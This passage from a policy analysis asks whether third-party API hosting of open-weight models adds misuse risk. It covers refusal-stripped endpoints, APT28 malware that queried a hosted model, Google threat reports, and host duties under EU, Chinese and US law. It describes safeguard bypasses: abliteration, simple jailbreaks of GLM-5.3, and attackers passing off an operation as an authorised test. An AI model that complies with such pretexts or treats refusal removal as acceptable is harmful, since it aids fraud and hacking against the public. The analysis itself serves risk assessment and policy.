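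Hugging Face's record with image generators is similar. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June that the company had removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes after earlier press investigations, but many others remained. In a July letter to the company, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a review of nearly 500 Spaces, which are small apps hosted on Hugging Face's own site. Only 3% showed signs of checking their outputs, and none checked the prompts or images that users sent. These findings concern images, but they suggest that a company that can monitor an app's traffic may not do so.

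Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers of altered models accounted for over 60% of downloads, so Hugging Face could apply firmer enforcement to most of these downloads by reviewing a small share of the accounts. It couldn't recall existing copies, though, and Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he is working to keep the program available if sites like Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

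Sokhansanj points out that download counts also don't measure the use of altered models through endpoints. A host can download a model once and serve it to thousands of people.

### Endpoints sold without refusals

Hadley imagined a frontier model with its refusals removed, running as a hosted service "from a permissive jurisdiction" and open to anyone with an account. abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, now runs a service of this kind. It made its own altered version of GLM-5.3 and began selling access by early September 2026, about a month after Z.ai released the original. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company doesn't offer the altered weights for download, so it could withdraw its copy completely. But other people's altered versions of GLM-5.3 would remain available.

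The company says it removed only the refusals and the model reasons and writes code as well as before, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Hadley is less confident about the technique in general, and notes that models with their refusals removed can perform measurably worse and behave quite differently from the originals.

#### What the sellers say it is for

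On its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company seeks business from red teams, which have permission to attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, and from trust-and-safety teams, which need examples of abuse to train software that recognises it. It also seeks business from machine-learning researchers, defence contractors and anyone who needs synthetic training data that other models refuse to write.

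There is real demand for endpoints without refusals. Many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and security, and commercial APIs had blocked Hugging Face's security team, though that team managed with an ordinary open-weight model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, reports that some security firms valued uncensored models for advanced red-teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models. An endpoint without refusals is most useful to defenders who lack the staff or hardware to prepare their own model, and it helps attackers in the same position just as much.

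#### What the controls do

abliteration.ai told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. It also sells a Policy Gateway, which checks each request against rules and allows it, refuses it, rewrites it, removes private details or passes it to someone for review. The gateway can send a record of each decision to the customer's own logging system. *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, another of the company's pages, adds quotas for each user and project, and access that the customer can revoke.

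The customer writes the gateway's rules, so a bank could stop an employee from asking for help with harassment while letting its red team ask for attack code. This protects the bank from its staff, but it doesn't protect the public from a customer who sets up an account to commit fraud and writes no rules. In one example on the home page, the gateway allows a request for attack code because it matched an "authorized" security policy, but the customer decides what is authorised.

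The host could check that a customer is a security firm, and Hadley thinks hosts are well placed to investigate customers who run models without refusals at scale. SC Media reports that abliteration.ai had not yet introduced robust identity checks, though it was working on ways to prevent violence. By default, the company does not store prompts or answers, which makes it hard to discover later that a supposed red team had no permission to attack anything.

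#### How much more harm than an ordinary endpoint

How much difference removing refusals makes depends on how well the original model refuses. In a pilot test for Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation he runs, Hadley graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models complied 17% of the time when a request stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the same request claimed to be for research. Two abliterated models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing refusals therefore helps people who are willing to lie about their purpose less than those who aren't, but it helps both considerably.

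GLM-5.3's refusals were weaker to begin with, so removing them takes away less protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the unaltered model for Anthropic and bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and benefits from the comparison, but other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

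If the bypass rates carried over to real misuse, between 64% and 100% of attempted harm would get past the refusals of an ordinary GLM-5.3 endpoint. An altered copy that never refused would let all of it through, adding at most 36 percentage points. This assumes that everybody knows the bypass techniques and uses them. The altered endpoint adds much more for people who would give up after a refusal, and they are also the least likely to set up a server. An endpoint that advertises the absence of refusals may also attract people who had never thought of looking for a jailbreak.

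The altered endpoint looks even worse when compared with a world in which no host serves GLM-5.3. The host would stop almost none of the hacking its customers attempt, so it would barely reduce harm from switchers, and almost everything new entrants attempt would get through. The company could still turn away misusers with identity checks and suspend suspicious accounts, but it would have to rely on these measures alone, whereas an ordinary host also has refusals and filters.

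#### Small models and several sellers

abliteration.ai has competitors. Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated* offers an altered Qwen model with 27 billion weights, intended mainly for research and experiments. At four bits per weight, those take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. An endpoint for this model saves its users the price of a card or a few cents an hour in rent, so it probably attracts few people who couldn't have run the model themselves. The altered GLM-5.3 is a stronger model and much harder to run at home.

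AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a single API for altered models, including GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Several hosts serve each model, and the router can choose the cheapest or switch to another when one runs out of capacity. When abliteration.ai launched its altered GLM-5.3, the investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a "grey market" in jailbroken models in Gizmodo. As with ordinary endpoints, a single host that withdraws its altered model would probably prevent little misuse.

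### Goodfire's restrictions

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, served an open Llama model through a service called Ember. Unlike an ordinary endpoint, Ember let customers change how the model worked, without changing its weights, by turning its features up or down. A feature is a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as a formal tone or a programming language.

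The same control could have made the model more likely to produce harmful outputs. McGrath explains in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing Ember. It also filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could request access to study the removed features, and Goodfire reviewed each request.

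Someone with the Llama weights could look for the missing features without getting past Goodfire's filters. The restrictions would have prevented nothing if everyone who wanted to misuse those features could do that, but finding features and learning to steer with them takes expertise, and Ember supplied the features and the steering controls ready-made. Goodfire's restrictions make sense if some customers could misuse a feature with a slider but couldn't have found it in the weights. Its researcher access is also a more selective answer to the complaint about excessive refusals than abliteration.ai's, because Goodfire kept the dangerous features from the public and considered who was asking before it made an exception.

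## What recorded misuse shows

In July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team found new malware, known as LAMEHUG or PROMPTSTEAL, in phishing emails to Ukrainian officials. The malware got its commands from an open-weight model through Hugging Face's API, which makes it the clearest recorded case of misuse of such a model through an API. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the malware to APT28, a Russian government-backed hacking group.

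### The APT28 malware

The malware was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it sent prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model, requesting one-line Windows commands to list details of the computer and its network and copy the victim's documents into a folder. The malware ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to a server the attackers controlled. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), this was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

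How the attackers got access to the API is less certain. Google thinks they probably used stolen tokens, the secret keys that link requests to an account. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, written for the security company Intezer, Fishbein (2026) says that nobody has established where the token came from. Fishbein treats the case as an example of free access, because a Hugging Face account doesn't require a payment card. A card check at sign-up might have slowed down someone opening free accounts, but not someone with a stolen token.

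APT28 could easily have run the model itself. At four bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on the consumer graphics card that GPUTable listed for rent at about four cents an hour. The group already ran a server to receive the stolen files and could have rented another for the model. It used Hugging Face anyway, so even a state's hackers may find an endpoint convenient enough to accept the risk that someone reads their prompts.

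The endpoint may also have provided cover, because in an office where people use AI tools, traffic to Hugging Face looks more ordinary than traffic to an unknown server. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for February 2026 describes a similar effect with a phishing kit that kept its images on a legitimate service, which made network filters less likely to block them. If such cover lets a switcher reach more victims, it raises k, the harm a switcher attempts through the endpoint relative to what they would attempt on their own machine.

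However, the model contributed little, since any competent programmer could have written the same commands directly into the malware. Fishbein explains that the main advantage of generating them anew each time is that antivirus software has no fixed text to look for.

By relying on Hugging Face, the attackers also gave defenders two opportunities that a server run by APT28 would not have offered. If Hugging Face had revoked the token or stopped serving the model, the malware on victims' computers would have received no more commands until the attackers changed it. Hugging Face could also in principle have traced the victims, because the requests came from the infected computers themselves.

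A filter would probably have missed the prompts, since a system administrator might ask for the same commands. Google says the prompts from HONESTCUE, another piece of malware, also look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what program sent them. A reviewer with logs would have had a better chance of spotting the misuse, because the same odd request would have arrived repeatedly from unrelated computers.

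The APT28 case shows that attackers misuse hosted open-weight models, but the group could have run the same attack without an endpoint, so it was a switcher rather than a new entrant. The case also weakens the expectation that well-resourced groups will avoid hosts.

### Counting the cases in Google's reports

Google publishes a regular report on how attackers use AI. Its sources are user accounts that misuse Google's Gemini models, malware samples, and investigations of break-ins by Google's Mandiant unit. Five issues appeared between November 2025 and November 2026. The table counts each hacking group, campaign or piece of malware once, in the issue where it first appears.

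| Issue | Closed service | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted model | More than one kind | Model or host not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| September 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The count leaves out research prototypes, attempts to copy Gemini by collecting its answers, and propaganda campaigns, for which Google gives no number. The figures for September and November cover only the cases in press accounts of those issues, so they are minimums. Some cases may overlap. For example, Google says UNC5673, a Chinese group in the May issue, has much in common with Temp.HEX from the February issue.

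In the only recorded case of misuse involving a hosted open-weight model, the attacker was APT28. In the self-hosted case, it was UNC6508, a group with links to China. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508 of breaking into organisations' cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there, where the companies that provide commercial models could not see it. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, points out that the victims supplied the computing power. The group therefore did not have to buy hardware, and its behaviour fits the argument that hosting adds no risk, which predicts that serious attackers will run models themselves.

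Two cases combined different kinds of access. In one, criminals used the sharing features of several chat services to publish instructions that tricked people into installing malware. Most of the services ran closed models, but one belonged to DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. In the other, Russian-speaking hackers built a system that used both frontier models and models they ran locally, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

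#### What the count can support

Closed services account for 21 of the 25 cases in which the kind of access is known. But at least 20 of those 21 involved Gemini, because Google can search only its own service's accounts. A similar company that hosted only open-weight models and searched its logs as carefully might have found mostly cases involving hosted open-weight models.

Malware that contacts a model while running gives a fairer sample, because anyone who takes it apart can see where it sends its prompts. Google and Fishbein describe seven such programs between them. Three call Gemini, and one calls OpenAI's GPT-4. APT28's program calls an open-weight model through Hugging Face, and another uses whatever AI tools it finds on the victim's computer. The seventh, PROMPTLOCK, runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on the infected machine, but researchers at New York University made it as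 a demonstration.

Of the six programs that weren't demonstrations, four relied on closed services and one on a hosted open-weight model. None brought its own model. This sample also overrepresents endpoints, but for a different reason. Malware has to be small, and downloading several gigabytes of weights onto an office computer is slow and easy to notice. The sample also misses attackers who use a model only to prepare, for instance to draft phishing emails, and leave no trace of it in the malware.

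Google's reports provide better evidence of what attackers prefer. Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones.

Other groups put effort into staying on closed services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 describes one that tried a script for opening premium accounts automatically, including the steps meant to verify that a customer is human. UNC5673 used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that losing one matters less. These groups could have avoided this trouble by running a smaller open-weight model. They evidently thought a more capable model was worth the monitoring and account closures.

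This is another reason to include closed services in the baseline for hosting. The automatic sign-ups also suggest that the number of closed accounts overstates how much misuse the closures prevent, even when the misuser has no weights to run instead.

#### When a host catches someone

The reports also include a case where hosting helped defenders. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, asked Gemini for help with a script that controlled infected computers. The script contained the address of the group's server and its encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the wider campaign. If the group had used a model on its own machine instead, Google would not have seen the script.

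In another case, a group used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses, and Google soon saw the group send phishing emails to all of them. The term mLs represents harms like these, which a host prevents among people who could have used their own copy.

The findings from the Gemini cases apply to open-weight models only if the host looks for misuse. Google had logs, a team of investigators, and evidence from break-ins to compare with the logs. A small host that stores no prompts has none of these, and its model could have answered TEMP.Zagros's question without anybody noticing the server address.

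### Servers left open by mistake

Many people who run open-weight models on their own machines accidentally let anyone on the internet use them. Fishbein cites a survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys that found more than 175,000 of these exposed servers. Usually, the software is set to accept connections from other computers and doesn't ask for a password. Fishbein reports that outsiders have linked exposed servers into anonymous networks for producing text in bulk, and that one criminal operation sells subscriptions to them.

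An exposed self-hosted server works as a public endpoint for any stranger who finds it. Its owner doesn't know this and so applies no controls. The stranger needs no hardware or account, and someone else pays for the electricity.

Fishbein compared exposed servers with four other ways attackers reach models: criminal services, go-betweens that accept anonymous payment for closed models, free access, and stolen keys. Fishbein scored each from 0 to 5, with 5 being best for an attacker, on how rarely the model refuses, how capable it is, whether it can use tools, how much text it will produce, and what it costs. Fishbein found exposed servers the most durable. They scored 5 for refusals, quantity and cost, but only 3 for capability and tools.

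Fishbein doesn't add up the scores, but the totals out of 25 are 21 for exposed servers, 20 for anonymous payment for closed models, 18 for free access, 17 for criminal services and 16 for stolen keys. The margins are small, and the scores are one researcher's judgement.

The low score for stolen keys is better supported. Fishbein's team found 647 keys for AI services inside programs submitted to a malware-scanning site, and about 99.5% no longer worked. The sample contained many old programs, so it is weak evidence about keys that thieves use the day they steal them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access, and victims with cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* estimates possible damage of $100,000 within minutes.

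Exposed servers lower the risk that a legitimate endpoint adds, because some people who seem to be new entrants would have found a model anyway. In the invented example, the endpoint has 60 new entrants and 40 switchers, so the host has to stop 60% of the harm to break even. If 20 of the new entrants would otherwise have used an exposed server, they count as switchers. The endpoint then has 40 new entrants and 60 switchers, and the host has to stop only 40% of the harm to break even.

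This applies mainly to small and medium-sized models. Fishbein found ordinary open-weight models on the exposed servers her team examined, and at least one model altered to remove its refusals. Few people leave a machine large enough for Kimi K3 running unattended with no password. Someone who wants a model that large still has to find a host, rent the hardware or steal it, as UNC6508 apparently did.

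### Why hosted misuse is easier to find

A host may have the prompts, account details and payment records of a person who misuses its model. If that person runs their own copy instead, the evidence stays on their computer unless the police seize the computer or the person exposes the evidence by mistake. The record therefore includes a larger share of hosted misuse cases than of local ones.

Differences in discovery rates can distort a count of misuse cases. Suppose 100 groups misuse hosted models and 400 misuse local copies. If investigators discover 20% of the hosted groups and 1% of the local ones, they record 20 hosted cases and 4 local ones. Hosted misuse then makes up 83% of the record but only 20% of the real total. Nobody knows the actual discovery rates, so the record can't be corrected for them.

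A second bias is that misuse of closed services is more likely to be recorded than misuse of hosted open-weight models. The large closed developers employ investigators and publish what they find. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Otto (2026) summarises the cases in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Hosts that serve open-weight models without retaining prompts or outputs have much less data to investigate.

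In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026), a deputy director at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products, and that this makes attacks with Chinese models harder to trace and stop. If so, the public record includes almost no misuse of the leading open-weight models through their developers' own APIs, however common it is. Lee wants governments to act on the problem, but the claim that developers don't report misuse doesn't depend on that view.

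One of Lee's examples shows how much can remain unknown even about a well-studied attack. In July 2026, attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. They got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised test. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, couldn't determine which model they had used.

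In the other example, the Taiwanese company TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled the volume of their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-weight models for reconnaissance and malware. This is probably the most important recorded misuse of open-weight models, but Lee doesn't say whether the groups used DeepSeek's service, another host or their own copies. The attacks would be evidence that hosting adds risk only if the groups used a hosted model and could not have done the same without it.

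The APT28 case became public because investigators found the malware in emails. Neither Google nor MITRE ATT&CK credits Hugging Face with discovering it. If APT28 had used the same endpoint only to write the malware, and not to control it, the code would not have contained the endpoint's address, and the case might well have gone into the last column of the table.

The two biases have opposite effects. Misuse is easier to find on hosted endpoints than on local copies, which makes endpoints in general look worse by comparison. But many hosts of open-weight models don't report misuse, which makes their endpoints look better than closed services. Google's reports record one case, which is consistent with hosted open-weight models being either a minor tool for attackers or a common one that few people investigate.

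### How much harm a model can add

If a model helps its users little more than a search engine would, an endpoint serving it adds little harm, however many new users it attracts. The evidence on how much models help differs greatly between hacking and biology.

#### Hacking

Google's judgement changed within months. In February 2026 it had seen no state group or propaganda campaign gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. In May it reported the first exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login step. Google didn't identify the model used, but doubted it was Gemini. It warned the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

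By September, Google had described criminals whose AI agents compromised thousands of login details in under six hours. In November it described the Russian-speaking group that combined frontier and local models. The group's system compares widely used software before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that haven't installed the update. Google believes this was the first attack in which no human took part at any stage. Stolen data on the group's server came from French media, entertainment and education websites.

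More attempts don't always mean more damage. After two flaws in the web language PHP were fixed on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise coincides with better models, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI.

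Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a public API for a recent open model offers substantial help to people who couldn't run it themselves. The 2025 APT28 case is a poor guide to this risk because the malware used a model that was small even then, to generate commands that needed no AI.

#### Biology

The best direct test of how much a model helps beginners concerns laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants then attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

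The models made no significant difference. Of the participants who had them, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those who had only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered participants or helped them considerably.

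Novices are the right people to study here because they, more than professional teams, resemble the new entrants an endpoint might attract. If the result held for today's models, hosting one would add little biological risk from novices, because most would lack the necessary laboratory skills with or without a model.

But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which open-weight models surpassed long ago. The trial measured how much models help people who already have the internet, so it can't show whether a public API adds anything beyond downloadable weights. Its results don't apply to text that is harmful as soon as the model writes it, such as a threat or a fraudulent email, because using such text takes no laboratory work.

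### An analogy with sexual images

The record for image generation, unlike the record for text, includes a period when the weights were public, followed by one when simple services did the same job. This is only an analogy for language models, because the models, the harm and the users all differ.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. People soon adapted it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Many could run it on an ordinary computer, but they had to install software and learn how to use it. Websites and apps then reduced the process to uploading a photograph. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the research company Graphika, found that 34 such services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

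In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit posted photographs with its chatbot, Grok. Users asked it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X began to restrict the feature on 9 January 2026.

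The estimate includes people in swimwear and underwear, and some of the subjects may have consented to the pictures. But capable generators had been free to download for more than three years, and these numbers are hard to explain if everyone who wanted such images was already making them at home. Either Grok drew in a large number of people who had not made such images before, or it let existing misusers make far more of them.

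The figures don't measure the size of either effect. Lakatos counted visitors, some of whom may have left without making anything. The Center counted images, but nobody has a count of the images people made on their own computers.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller jump with text. Grok put the tool, the victims' photographs and an audience in one place, so a user could harm someone with a single public reply. An API doesn't give its user access to victims or an audience, and the user has to write some code or find an app built on it. A sexual image also does harm as soon as others see it, whereas an attacker with a working exploit still has to find a target and gain something from the attack.

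The baseline also differs, because people who want text can already use closed chatbots and older open-weight models. Grok's users had alternatives too, but most large image services refused requests to undress real people in images. Grok's image generator was also closed, so X's users could not have downloaded it.

The effect may be larger for text than for images in one respect, because Kimi K3 is much harder to run at home than Stable Diffusion. If a few installation steps kept many people from making images, the cost of renting a server should deter even more people from running Kimi K3. The closest text equivalent is probably an app built on an endpoint for one harmful purpose.

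### Measuring misuse before and after hosting

The record contains no study that tracks misuse of one model before and after a host first served it, or that compares misuse of the same model across hosts. Every estimate of the number of new entrants therefore rests on prices, anecdotes or analogy.

The simplest study would count recorded attacks that used the model before and after its first public endpoint opened, and do the same for a model of similar ability whose availability didn't change. The second model is needed because misuse of AI is growing in general. As a hypothetical example, if attacks with the newly hosted model rose from 40 to 70 a month while those with the other rose from 50 to 60, the estimated effect of hosting would be (70 − 40) − (60 − 50), or 20 attacks a month. This method assumes that the two models would otherwise have followed the same trend.

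Researchers rarely have a long period to study when a model's weights are public but no API serves it, because endpoints tend to open before the weights are released or soon after. Losses or restrictions of API access would be easier to study. When a model loses its last convenient host, or a large host adds identity checks, researchers could see whether attacks fall or the same groups continue by other means. They could also make a first estimate of r, the share of blocked switchers who return to their own copies.

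The researchers couldn't rely on hosts' logs to count attacks, because the logs would begin on the day the endpoint opened and misuse would appear to rise from zero. They would need evidence from victims, such as malware samples, phishing reports and investigations of break-ins. It would still be hard to tell which model an attacker used. Google couldn't tell for the zero-day, and Dream couldn't for the attack on Taiwan. Malware that contacts a model while it runs is easier to classify, but only a handful of examples are known.

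Comparing hosts looks more practical. Moonshot and Together served the same K3 weights under very different controls. If both ran the same classifier over their traffic and published the share of accounts it flagged, the difference would indicate how strongly misusers favour the laxer host. The comparison wouldn't show how many misusers were new entrants. To estimate that, a host could require a phone number from a random half of new customers and count how much misuse each half attempted, though some of the people deterred by the requirement would go elsewhere.

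Aggregators are best placed to track users across hosts. OpenRouter, for example, can link the requests that one account sends to several hosts. It could classify prompts in memory and keep only the totals for each model and host, then publish a comparison without storing what its customers wrote.

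## What the law and hosts' own rules require

In China, a company that offers a language model to the public has legal duties about how people use it, whether or not the company trained the model. European and American laws on advanced AI put their main duties on the developer. This difference hardly matters for closed models, because the developer usually controls access too. But when other companies host an open-weight model, the developer can't see what their customers do with it. The hosts can see this, but few of the European and American duties apply to them.

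| Law | What a developer owes when it releases weights | What a third-party host owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Very little, unless it changes the model substantially or builds a product on it |
| China's Interim Measures | Nothing for the release alone | Content control, action against illegal use, records and reports, if it serves the public in mainland China |
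| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, if the developer is large enough | Nothing |
| US federal law | Nothing specific to AI | Reports of child sexual abuse material it knows about |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they bind the model's "provider". Article 3 defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. OpenAI is therefore the provider of gpt-oss-120b. Groq serves the model under OpenAI's name, but did not develop it or bring it to market first. The Act also covers distributors, but only of finished AI systems, not models, and their duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment.

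The Act covers some serving. Its recitals list APIs and downloads among the ways to place a model on the market, so a developer that offers a model through an API before releasing the weights is already a provider.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it for regulators, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source exemption removes the first two duties if the provider publishes the weights and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of those models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if the weights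 are public.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open weights after release, and so encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. A host may receive those warnings, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't oblige it to act on them.

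A host that alters a model can become a provider itself under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so abliteration.ai could sell its altered GLM-5.3 in Europe without coming near the threshold, even though this alteration matters more for misuse than many that use far more computing power.

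Hosts that build their own chat service have some further duties, such as making clear to users that they are talking to a machine. That disclosure protects users from deception but does little to stop them from using the service to harm others.

### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. Article 22 includes services offered through APIs. A company that hosts another developer's weights therefore has the same duties as one that trained its own model.

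The host is responsible for what the model generates. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating and remove that content, correct the model and tell the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and report the matter. A service that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Zero data retention makes these duties hard to meet, since a host that discards every prompt has little to record or report.

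The Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to an American host that serves Kimi K3 only to users outside the mainland, and they probably don't apply to publishing weights for those users to download.

Özcan and colleagues note that the Measures cover both open and closed models, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to risks specific to advanced AI. The Measures show that a law can impose duties on those who serve a model regardless of who trained it, but they are weaker evidence that such duties prevent hacking or fraud. The reports also go to Chinese authorities, not the public, so hosts could comply fully without filling the gap in the public record that Lee complained about.

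### The United States

No federal law specifically regulates releasing or serving language models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Hosts must also obey laws that aren't specific to AI. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to look for it, and this law probably covers companies that run models for others. OpenRouter has screened every request since October, which goes beyond what the law requires. Prosecutors can also charge a company that knowingly helps with fraud or hacking. Because these laws depend on what the host knows, a host that stores no prompts and runs no filters is less likely to incur a duty than one that monitors requests.

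The government has other ways to restrict access. Rep. Lieu's office reported that the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Such limits could work because Anthropic held the weights. An order about an open-weight model could bind American hosts, but it would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

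The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review of powerful models, which apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

State laws focus on developers even more than Europe's do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers. According to Brookings, SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier California bill, SB 1047,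 would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could add duties for hosts even if Congress did not.

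#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not apply to ordinary third-party hosts. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duty to publish a safety framework applies only to frontier developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A cloud company that trains its own large models could meet that test, but its framework would not have to cover other developers' models that it serves to customers, such as Kimi K3.

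The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, which is what a host does, but its duties apply to developers. A developer that releases a model's weights or starts to let customers fine-tune it may have made a "substantial modification" and have to assess the risk again. But Fireworks, a host, can offer customers full-parameter training of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot developed, without triggering that duty.

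The bill would also exclude most recorded misuse, because it covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nearly every fraud and most computer break-ins fall below those thresholds. Developers may disregard information that people could easily find elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. This rule is stricter than the argument that hosting adds no risk, because a company couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

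These definitions may change. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the bill since July, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally on the new version. The focus on developers predates both versions. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that a June draft left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's obligations largely mirrored the state laws.

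#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Its requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency would apply to frontier laboratories, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

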